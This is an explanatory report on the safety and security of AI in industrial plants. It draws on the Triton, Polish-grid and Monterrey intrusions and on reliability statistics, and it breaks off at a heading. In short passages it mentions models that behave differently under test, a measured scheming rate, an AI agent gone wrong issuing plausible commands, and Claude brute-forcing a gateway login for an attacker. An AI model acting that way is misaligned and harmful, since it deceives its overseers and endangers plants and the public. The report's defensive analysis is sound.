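Drills show whether those people can do the job. SANS recommends that engineers lead a quarterly exercise in which staff talk through an incident. Organisations that practise realistic responses are 1.7 times more likely to report strong preparedness, according to Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*, but both measures are self-assessments, and well-run companies may both practise more and prepare better in other ways. Talking through an incident also can't reveal that a valve has seized or that the night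 shift has never opened it. A waterworks that uses AI should sometimes switch it off for a whole shift and have the operators diagnose faults as well as turn valves. Staff should also practise without the usual phones, because the attackers of the Ukrainian grid cut those too.

The plan needs a time limit for taking over manually. The town's water tank in the earlier example holds 280 cubic metres of water at a level of 2.8 metres. If the inlet closes while the town uses 80 cubic metres an hour, the tank empties in three and a half hours, so a crew that takes three hours to arrive has half an hour to fix the problem. The plan should also limit how long manual operation may continue before the plant reduces output or shuts down safely. Otherwise exhausted staff will be tempted to turn the AI back on before anyone knows what went wrong.

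Operators in 2015 had an unmistakable sign of trouble because they could see the cursor moving by itself. An AI agent that has gone wrong might issue plausible commands from its own account, as it does every day. ICS-CERT advises plants to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation, so the decision to remove an AI can't depend on the AI's own assessment. The waterworks might require staff to go to manual control when:

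- an independent meter disagrees with the screen by more than its known error;
- the AI sends a command outside the operating envelope, even if the PLC rejects it;
- someone has changed the model or its permissions without going through management of change;
- any operator on shift thinks the AI is unsafe, with or without proof.

Staff must then be able to cut every route through which the AI can act. In Ukraine, disabling one administrator account did not stop the attackers because they had another. An AI agent may also hold several passwords or reach the same pump through two programs. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies rehearse cutting remote access and separating the control system from other networks, and the same drill would work for an AI.

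A fallback also makes it easier for operators to turn off a system they doubt. The Ukrainian operators could shut down SCADA because they had another way to restore power. At a plant that can't run without its AI, switching off the AI means stopping the plant, so operators will want to be very sure something is wrong before they do it, and by then the damage may have happened.

### Processes too fast or complex for people

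Some processes happen too fast for anyone to run by hand. PNNL, a US government laboratory, estimates that relays and breakers clear a nearby fault on a transmission line in around five cycles of the alternating current. On Ukraine's 50-hertz grid that is a tenth of a second, too short a time for an operator to have noticed the fault.

The Ukrainian crews decided which lines to reconnect and when, which people can do over minutes or hours. They never did the relays' work. A process that fast needs a simple automatic fallback that keeps working when SCADA and the AI are both off. The AI should also not be able to change the fallback device's settings. The 2016 attackers tried to disable the relays over the network, and if an AI had permission to adjust them, a faulty model or an intruder using the AI could disable them too.

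Complexity is a harder problem, because an owner might use AI to coordinate thousands of batteries and solar panels, or to run a plant closer to its limits than a simple controller could. Suppose the AI can safely run a plant at 95 per cent of capacity and the older controls can manage only 80. The plant can still fall back on the older controls if it can drop to 80 per cent quickly and its customers can do without the difference. If they can't, the plant depends on the AI, however well the staff are trained. The owner can avoid this by keeping spare capacity elsewhere, but that uses up some of the expected savings from the AI.

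## Triton: an attack on the safety system, and how much proof such a system needs

The malware that cut power in Kyiv in 2016 included a tool to disable protective relays, but the tool failed. In 2017 attackers got further, reaching the computers that stop a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Engineers in dangerous industries try to keep such safety systems separate from ordinary controls, but that separation broke down at the Saudi plant. Engineers also demand numerical proof that the safety systems work, which is hard to produce for any complex software and harder still for an AI model that its developer keeps changing.

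### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. E&E News reports that Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical launched it as a joint venture, and that it makes more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year. Its safety instrumented systems, which cut the fuel or close a valve when a reading passes a fixed limit, used Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. According to Dark Reading, the controllers covered tasks such as burner management and sulphur recovery.

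The attackers entered the company's IT network in May 2017. In June, one of the emergency shutdown systems malfunctioned and the plant stopped. According to an article that InfoSec News circulated, the outage was put down to a mechanical glitch. This was a reasonable guess, because safety controllers are built to stop the plant when they detect an internal fault. A bad circuit board can therefore cause a needless shutdown that also looks like proof that the protection works.

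At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. After a second unexplained shutdown in two months, the owners called in investigators, who found the malware now known as Triton.

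The attackers revealed themselves while trying to reprogram the safety controllers. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that a check on the code failed, so the controllers shut the process down. A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares their results. This catches a broken chip but would not catch malicious code that ran identically on all three.

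### What a working attack could have done

Someone who controls a safety controller can shut down the plant at will, which is expensive. They can also load a program that ignores dangerous readings, and nobody would notice until the plant needed the controller's protection. To cause a disaster, the attackers would then have had to use the ordinary control system to push the process into a dangerous state. At this plant, that could have caused explosions and released toxic gas. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek.

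The evidence for that intention is weaker than the evidence for the break-in. The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant unit investigated, had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage, and it thought they had stopped the plant by accident. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes this assessment, but the headline's attribution to Iran now looks doubtful. In March 2022 the United States unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry (Fortune, 2022). The indictment doesn't name the plant, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) does.

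The attackers had got into the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers. McMillan's *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that Schneider declined to say how. The controllers also have a physical key switch that can block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows them. The safety system ran on separate hardware from the process controls, but a single intruder could still reach both.

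### The targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines its four safety integrity levels (SIL) on two scales. For functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as the second valve that stops the town's water tank from overflowing, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions needed more often or all the time, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

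The table gives the bands as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). It also shows the smallest failure-free record needed for 95 per cent confidence that a system is good enough for each band.

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Demands without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
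| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A non-binding annex to the standard gives figures ten times higher, such as 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1, because it uses the stricter end of each band.

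### Where the number of tests comes from

Suppose engineers simulate a dangerously high water level n times, and the second valve closes every time. If the valve's true probability of failure were p, the probability of n successes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true figure is below p, the engineers need a run so long that luck would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time:

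(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For p = 0.01, the exact answer is 299 demands. If the valve sticks once during the tests and the engineers change nothing, they need 473 demands in all to reach the same conclusion.

A system in continuous operation has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without a failure, where λ is the failure rate per hour. This probability falls to 0.05 at t ≈ 3 / λ. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one plant.

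Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a faultless test of 1,000 hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure and only about a 10 per cent chance of a full year. To conclude more than this, the observer must already have strong reasons to trust the program.

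Many people have read the paper as setting a fixed limit on proof. Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, wrote that it showed that statistics cannot establish SIL 2 to SIL 4 in advance. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set such a limit, because what engineers can prove depends on the system and the evidence. The table supports them. Nobody can wait 342 years, but simulating 3,000 high water levels at ten seconds each takes a little over eight hours.

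Littlewood and Strigini add that even when simulation makes it easy to run many tests, engineers have to trust the simulator and whatever decides if each answer was right. Judging the result is easy for the valve, since it either closed or did not. For a language model that diagnoses alarms, an expert has to mark the answers. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 diagnoses would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

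The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real demands. Engineers can list most of the ways a tank overfills, but they can't easily write a representative sample of everything that might go wrong in a refinery, and the rarest emergencies are missing from the records. Some language models can recognise a test, so they may behave differently in the plant. An attacker makes this worse by choosing the input. A model that fails on one ordinary case in 10,000 may fail every time on a sentence written to mislead it.

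### What a new version does to the count

Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts its test record unless the engineers can justify keeping the old data, and that the result holds only for the same hardware and pattern of use.

This conflicts with the habit of releasing a product and fixing faults as they appear. Suppose one program runs for 10,000 hours without failing, while another fails ten times in the same period and is repaired each time. Neither has a known fault at the end, but the second probably contains more faults of the kind that were repaired. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, while rare ones remain. In some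 large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing faults after release works well for those that annoy many users every day, but does little about a fault that appears once in a plant's lifetime.

An old version's record can still count as evidence for an updated one. Suppose engineers were 95 per cent sure that the old version met its target, and are 90 per cent sure that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. If they know nothing about how the new version would perform if that behaviour did change, they can be only about 86 per cent sure that it meets the target (0.95 × 0.90). For a PLC program, they can often raise the 90 per cent by comparing the two versions line by line. Retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, and comparing those numbers doesn't show which answers will differ.

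At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, each version is in service for about 1,750 hours. To collect 300,000 hours on one version, 171 plants would have to run it continuously until the next version replaced it. A plant could insist on a frozen version instead. The developer would then have to keep an old model available for years, and the plant would miss later improvements, including security fixes.

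### How far identical plants can share a record

Pooling shortens the wait. A hundred plants that run the same version can collect 300,000 hours in 125 days.

Those hours are not the same evidence as 34 years on one plant, although the formula treats them as equal. If a hundred waterworks in northern Europe started on 1 April, they would finish in early August without having run the model through a winter. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing and then failed on the next leap day. Running more copies would not have revealed the fault any sooner, because they would all have failed on the same day.

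The plants also have to be alike in practice. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody has a method for predicting its reliability at one site from its record at another. A waterworks fed by a river and one fed by a borehole may use the same model but give it different inputs. The owners also need to report every failure, including embarrassing ones. If those conditions are met, pooling is the most practical way to build up a record for AI in plants, but it favours suppliers who rarely change their product.

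### Why a second copy of a model adds little

Engineers often get high reliability from mediocre parts by using two of them. If each of two channels fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Common-cause failures spoil this. If a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

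With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, P = 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 1,000. Sharing a tenth of their failures makes the two channels about ten times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. A third channel with the same shared cause would hardly help, because the shared-failure term would stay at 0.001.

Two copies of one AI model have the same training data and blind spots, and they tend to give the same answer to the same input. If one copy fails once in 100 demands and the two share 90 per cent of their failures, both fail together about once in 111 demands. Randomness in the output may make the copies disagree sometimes, which helps if the plant has a safe response to disagreement. But when both make the same mistake, their agreement may reassure the operator. The same problem arises if a plant uses one copy to run the process and another to check it.

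Models from different developers should do better, though not as well as independent channels. Some inputs are simply hard, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, so two models can tend to fail on the same ones even if neither has copied anything from the other. Suppose one demand in 50 is hard, each of two models fails on half of the hard ones at random, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each model fails once in 100 demands, and both fail on the same demand once in 200, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

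Experiments with ordinary software support the same conclusion. In a 1986 study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, separately written programs failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A later analysis of the same data still found that a majority vote among three programs was five to nine times as reliable as one program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also find clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement on its size. A second, different model is worth having, but the plant can't multiply the two models' failure rates and use the result in its safety case.

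### Can evidence about the design replace the tests?

Daniels and Tudor think the industry should stop relying on this kind of statistics. They argue that software does not wear out and that its probability of success changes from run to run because its memory and surroundings change. They prefer evidence that engineers wrote clear requirements, checked each step and, where practicable, proved mathematically that the program meets its specification. Aviation takes roughly this approach, with a software standard that requires a disciplined process but sets no failure rate. By their account, in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to that standard failed to meet its requirements.

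That strong record shows that an industry can reach high safety without 300,000-hour tests. But the requirements can be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software followed its specification, which required it to push the nose down after a sensor failed. Tudor works for D-RisQ, which sells proof tools, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice helps but complain that industry has collected little evidence of how much. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the recommended practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system.

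The argument is much weaker for a language model than for a PLC. A proof needs an exact specification. "Close the valve if the level exceeds 3.5 metres" is one, but nobody can write down the correct response to every question a refinery might put to a model. Aviation's record comes from software that people wrote to stated requirements and could trace line by line. Developers don't write a neural network's behaviour that way, so the record is weak evidence about neural networks. And since Daniels and Tudor believe that failure-free hours prove less than the formula suggests, their paper does not support a supplier who wants to run fewer tests and offer no other evidence.

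### What AI developers' safety cases leave out

Developers have begun to borrow the safety case, which many industries use to organise their evidence about design. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their policies for advanced models. In these documents, "safety" has the developers' wider meaning.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compared this work with established practice in safety engineering. They found that it concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer typically tests a finished model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and argues from the results that it is safe to deploy. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are one step among many. A proper case would start with a list of hazards before training, record what the developer did about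 each, continue until the model's retirement, and name the person who accepts any remaining risk.

The paper suggests that AI developers could adopt something like SILs. Several developers already have graded levels, but these mostly set out which safeguards a model needs at a given level of ability, whereas a SIL limits how often a protection may fail. The paper mentions one result that resembles such a limit. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that a training method had cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That would take the model from below SIL 1 to the edge of SIL 2 if scheming counted as a failure on demand and the tests were representative, but neither condition is safe to assume.

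The paper sets out principles and a worked example about deception and weapons, but doesn't test whether better safety cases lead to fewer accidents. It also predicts that many of the numerical methods will transfer badly to frontier AI. Its most useful point for a plant owner is that a developer's safety case can't replace the plant's own. A developer can document training and tests, but it doesn't know which valve the model will influence or how long the operators would have to correct a mistake.

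### Standards for AI in safety functions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have tried to fill the gap. Their technical report TR 5469 came out in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they touch a safety function:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety system, either making its decisions (A1) or doing something less direct, such as diagnosis (A2).
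- **Level B:** engineers use the AI to develop the safety system, for example to write its program.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside and so well isolated that it can't affect the safety function.

It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing standards and Class II with existing standards plus extra methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep-learning models mostly belong in Class II or III. A small network that reads one gauge might reach Class II, but a general-purpose language model would probably fall into Class III, which the scheme supports only at level D. This fits the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions. A model at levels A to C must also stop learning before it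 enters service.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that courts may still treat such a document as the profession's view of good practice. He also argues that TR 5469's description of an AI system, in which an ordinary algorithm consults a model and produces something like a prediction, does not fit a neural network that continuously adjusts an aircraft's controls. The description may not fit industrial controllers that learn, either.

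A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, has been in development since May 2024. Comments on the draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) described the aim as bringing ordinary safety management to AI developers, including control of requirements and versions and solid proof that a concept works. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk after an accident, and that one day an engineer may have to justify not having used it.

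### A simple protective layer around the AI

Littlewood and Strigini's solution is to design plants so that no complex program needs extreme reliability. The AI runs the process, and a small, separate system stops the process at a fixed limit. At the waterworks, an AI could choose how far to open the inlet valve while the second sensor and valve stay as they are. Engineers can test the separate system thousands of times and read all its logic, so they don't have to prove that the AI is almost never wrong.

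They do have to know how often the AI is wrong. The rate of accidents is the rate of demands on the protection multiplied by the probability that the protection fails. If the tank approaches its rim once a year and the second valve fails once in 1,000 demands, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If the AI fills the tank closer to the top and causes ten demands a year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years, even though nobody has changed the safety system. Level C describes this indirect effect, so running on a different computer would not be enough to qualify the waterworks AI for level D.

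A demand rate is much easier to measure than a SIL. If one plant runs for three years (about 26,000 hours) without a demand, we can be 95 per cent confident that the AI causes fewer than one demand a year. A further layer, such as an overflow pipe, can supply the rest of the protection. A pipe that fails one time in ten would bring the accident rate in the first example down to once in 10,000 years, provided that the same frost doesn't both block the pipe and jam the valve.

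The limit has to allow for the time the valve takes to close. If the inlet delivers 200 cubic metres an hour and the second valve takes three minutes to close, up to 10 cubic metres still come in after the sensor trips. If the floor area is 100 square metres, the water rises by up to 10 centimetres, so the sensor must sit at least that far below the rim. Setting it much lower is safer but wastes capacity. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and the owner gains nothing from using the AI.

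A protective layer also catches only the hazards its designers thought of. The second valve prevents a flood but does nothing if the AI adds too little chlorine. An AI that controls many pumps and valves could create a dangerous combination of conditions even though every reading is within its limit. Engineers therefore need to repeat the hazard analysis when they install the AI, even if they leave the old protection in place.

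The AI must also have no access to the safety layer. A coding agent that writes PLC programs would normally run on an engineering workstation, which is where the Triton attackers got in. If that workstation can also load programs into the safety controllers, a faulty or hijacked agent could remove the protection meant to make its mistakes harmless. Safety controllers therefore need a separate workstation that the agent can't reach, and a key switch that stays locked except while an engineer is at the cabinet making an approved change.

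## The attacks on Polish energy plants in December 2025: neglected basic security

The hackers who attacked Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 mostly logged in, because many of the devices they damaged still had default passwords. The Triton attackers, by contrast, had to write malware for an unusual safety controller. The hackers in Poland attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, two heating plants and a factory during freezing weather. They wanted to destroy equipment and data and asked for no ransom. No customer lost heat or electricity. People who run plants prefer to leave working equipment alone, since any change might stop it. The Polish attacks are a chance to examine how much of the damage that habit explains.

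### Default passwords at the wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff on site. The regional grid company monitors and controls the substation through a remote terminal unit, a controller that exchanges data with the company's SCADA system. Engineers log in remotely through a gateway that is also the site's firewall.

CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reported in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the gateway at every affected farm accepted logins from the internet with a password and no second factor, such as a code from a phone. Some gateways had also contained serious vulnerabilities for long periods. The attackers erased the gateways, so investigators couldn't tell exactly how the break-in happened. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password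 may have given the attackers access to several farms.

Once inside, the attackers used default passwords on five kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | What the attackers did |
| --- | --- |
| Hitachi remote terminal units | Loaded corrupted firmware (built-in software), so the unit restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika remote terminal units | Ran a command to delete all files |
| Hitachi protective relays, in two cases | Deleted essential files, so the relay shut down and could not restart |
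| Operators' computers | Ran a wiper, a program that destroys files |
| Moxa converters, which connect older devices to the network | Reset them, changed the password and gave them an unreachable address |

The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid that day.

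Where operators had changed the password on their computers, the attackers tried to guess it, failed and left the computers undamaged. They seem to have automated part of the attack, working through the addresses on each network in ascending order. When an attempt failed, they did not continue to later addresses in that segment, so one well-protected device may have prevented attacks on others.

The farms' controllers also didn't check firmware for a digital signature, which shows that it comes from the manufacturer. Hitachi added this check in version 13.2.1 of its firmware, but owners had to switch it on. Only one of the four versions in use at the farms was recent enough to include it, and nobody had switched the check on. Even if they had, attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in version 13.7.7.

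### The large heating plant: an office security tool stops the wiper

One of the two heating plants, a combined heat and power plant that generates electricity and warms homes with the leftover heat, supplies nearly half a million customers. Here too, the attackers got in through remote-access accounts with no second factor. They took over a server that manages all the organisation's Windows computers and used it on 29 December to send out the same wiper that damaged operators' computers at the farms.

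The plant's antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but a second tool, called endpoint detection and response (EDR), stopped it. EDR is standard in IT departments and monitors what programs do instead of only checking whether a file is known to be malicious. The plant's EDR tool had placed decoy files on the computers and raised an alert when the wiper began to alter them. It halted the destruction on more than 100 machines, and a modified wiper failed later the same day. ESET, the security company that made the tool, has a commercial interest in this story, but CERT Polska's account matches it and doesn't name the product.

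Plant owners have reason to be wary of such tools, because a false alarm could stop a program that the process needs. Decoy files reduce the risk, since few legitimate programs would change them. But EDR protects ordinary computers and can't run on most PLCs. The attackers also got around it on at least one server by starting a different operating system and overwriting the disks directly. The case is good evidence for putting EDR on a plant's Windows computers, but it provides little evidence about how to protect controllers.

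The tool had also given earlier warnings. Between March and July 2025, intruders explored the network and opened files on computers with "scada" in their names. EDR flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords, yet in July the intruders copied the organisation's entire database of accounts. International Security Journal's *Why basic security gaps are the energy sector’s biggest problem* concludes that the attacker had nine months of undisturbed access. That assumes the same people came back in December, which CERT Polska could not confirm. Either way, the attackers in December still found remote-access accounts without two-factor authentication.

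### The smaller plant and the private mobile network

At about 7 a.m. on the same day, a steam turbine and the system that treats process water stopped at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed one of them had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks, so it investigated anyway and published the results in August 2026.

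The Hacker News (2026) notes that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had already mentioned two heat and power plants in January. He said then that critical infrastructure was never threatened, which according to the Polish government referred to the transmission network. But the attackers had stopped the turbine at the smaller plant.

They got there through a mobile network that the regional grid company used to reach remote equipment. The company gave each site a SIM card for a private APN (access point name), a section of the mobile network that is separate from the public internet. The sites needed to reach only the grid company, but the network let any device contact any other. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

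1. The attackers got into the gateway of a wind farm.
2. From there they reached the farm's mobile router. The grid company required its data to travel between the router and the remote terminal unit over a serial link, which limits what an intruder can do, and the farm complied. But the company had set no rules for the router's administration page, which anyone on the farm's ordinary network could reach.
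3. They logged in to the router, although the installer had changed its default password. CERT Polska doesn't know how they got the new one. From 18 December they used the router to search the private network.
4. They found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control network.
5. They explored the plant through this controller and, on Christmas Day, connected to three Siemens PLCs.
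6. On 29 December they stopped the PLCs and set new passwords to lock out the staff.

The attackers had also tried to guess the password of the plant's main firewall and failed twice, but the controller with the SIM card gave them another way in.

Staff began the recovery at about 7.30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. As in Ukraine, people who knew the equipment ended the outage quickly. The reset also erased the PLCs' logs, and the attackers had wrecked the controller they came through. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* says investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the wind farm's router ran old software that kept its event log through a factory reset. Newer versions of the software don't keep the log.

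### Who was responsible

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which others link to the FSB, Russia's security service. ESET attributed the attacks with medium confidence to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

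These conclusions rest on different evidence and may not conflict. ESET compared the wiper, and how the attackers distributed it, with earlier Sandworm attacks. It attributes only that part of the operation to Sandworm, and suggests that another group could have broken in first. CERT Polska considers the similarities too general to show who was responsible. At the factory, the attackers used a second wiper, which CERT Polska thinks was mostly written by a language model. It has no distinctive features that could help identify an author.

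In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Center 16, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. This supports CERT Polska's view, although the governments' statements don't rule out help from Sandworm.

### How much of this did caution cause?

CERT Polska documents the weaknesses but not why people left them in place, so the reasons are partly inferred. A useful test is whether fixing a weakness would have put the process at risk.

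Caution reasonably explains old firmware, because each update needs testing and a planned outage. It does not justify default passwords, which an installer can change before a site opens, when there is nothing to interrupt. Changing them later takes a visit and careful records, because a lost password could lock out an engineer in an emergency. But the attack showed that a farm can keep generating with its remote terminal unit out of action, so owners could have arranged with the grid company to take the unit offline for an hour without losing any output. A second login factor would not have interfered with the physical process either, because it affects only remote access.

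Cost is a better explanation for some of this. Dragos points out that wind and solar farms have tight budgets, need a lot of remote access and are often too small for security regulations to apply. Owners also tend to configure many sites identically, so an attack that works at one site works at the others.

The US agency CISA interviewed plant operators about the obstacles to adopting a related protection, which lets devices verify that a command is genuine. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, cost was a main barrier, since upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. Operators also had a real safety concern, because the protection relies on digital certificates, and an expired one might cause a device to discard a critical message. Responsibility was also split between operators, who managed the devices, and security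 teams, who managed the certificates. These reasons apply only partly to Poland, where changing a password required no new hardware.

Unclear responsibility for security was probably the most serious weakness at the smaller plant. The grid company ran the private network, an installer set up the farm's router, and the heating plant relied on a network whose settings it did not control. CERT Polska found in surveys that the same open configuration was common in Poland. Contractors' habits also mattered. When the attackers tried to guess the firewall's login, one username they tried was associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites.

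Poor password habits extend beyond Poland and small firms. CISA (2025) searched the network of a US critical infrastructure organisation and found no intruder, but its first recommendation was to stop storing passwords in plain text.

Poland has since tightened its cybersecurity law. Daily Mare's *A new cybersecurity law* (2026) reports that company boards are now responsible for the security of control systems. However, the law applies mainly to medium and large companies, and to small ones only in exceptional cases, according to Schoenherr's *New cybersecurity rules in Poland* (2026). A small wind farm may therefore not be covered, even if attackers could use it to reach a plant that heats a town.

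### Adding AI to equipment like this

An AI system brings new accounts. Suppose a forecasting service has an account at each of 30 wind farms, and each farm has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking its password. With 30 different passwords, an attacker gets into 0.3 farms a year on average. If the farms share one password, a leak anywhere opens all of them. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26,

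so the attacker gets into 7.8 farms a year on average, 26 times as many. Different passwords help less if the AI supplier stores them all in one place, because a break-in at the supplier would then expose every farm.

Frontier AI also brings new connections. An owner may restrict the link that carries data to the model but forget the administration page of the device that provides the link, as happened with the wind farm's router. CERT Polska advises owners to treat a private mobile network they can't inspect like the public internet, and to permit only the connections that a stated task requires. The same rule would suit a link to an AI supplier.

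Many older controllers obey any correctly formed command that reaches them and can't check who sent it. If the computer running an AI agent can send commands to such a controller, a read-only rule in the agent's settings gives little protection, because an intruder on that computer can ignore it. A separate device has to block the commands, or the plant can export the data through a one-way gateway.

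An agent that regularly changes settings would also make an attack harder to recognise. Staff at the smaller plant blamed the contractors who happened to be working there that morning. With an agent at work every day, staff would always have an innocent explanation for a stopped turbine. A language model might also attribute the stop to the agent's work, just as one might have attributed the broken centrifuges at Natanz to bad parts. The plant should therefore record every command the agent sends and keep the record where neither the agent nor a factory reset can erase it. It should also back up each PLC program after every approved change, so that staff restoring the plant in a hurry don't load an old version.

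Owners should do the basic security work before they connect the AI, starting with changing the default passwords on every device its network can reach. The attackers took 11 days to get from their first search of the private network to the attack on the smaller plant, and attackers who use AI may need less time. The contract for the AI should also name the person who changes its passwords and closes its accounts when a trial ends, because the plant may otherwise be left with a working login that nobody remembers.

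## AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers in 2026: less time to respond

In 2026, investigators found attackers using AI in real intrusions, and two companies tested how far commercial models could get in attacking industrial equipment. Plants commonly leave a known weakness in place until the next maintenance shutdown. Faster attacks make this riskier, because waiting is safe only if the shutdown comes before attackers can exploit the weakness.

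### The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 350 artifacts, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

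The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data that came back. In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office and can also be used to control equipment. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target, though the attacker hadn't asked it to look for one and showed no real knowledge of operational technology (OT). Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

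The case is good evidence that AI can direct an ordinary data thief towards a plant. An intruder who didn't know what the gateway was might have ignored it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), written for US water companies, concludes that more people can now attack OT.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Claude identified the gateway within hours, and Dragos says people usually take considerably longer but gives no figure. Dragos also found no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment, and as of May it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in a real attack. It concludes that plants need to monitor their networks as well as block intruders. Dragos sells monitoring software, though, and in this case a password that Claude couldn't guess was enough to block the attempt.

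### The US warning about Siemens controllers

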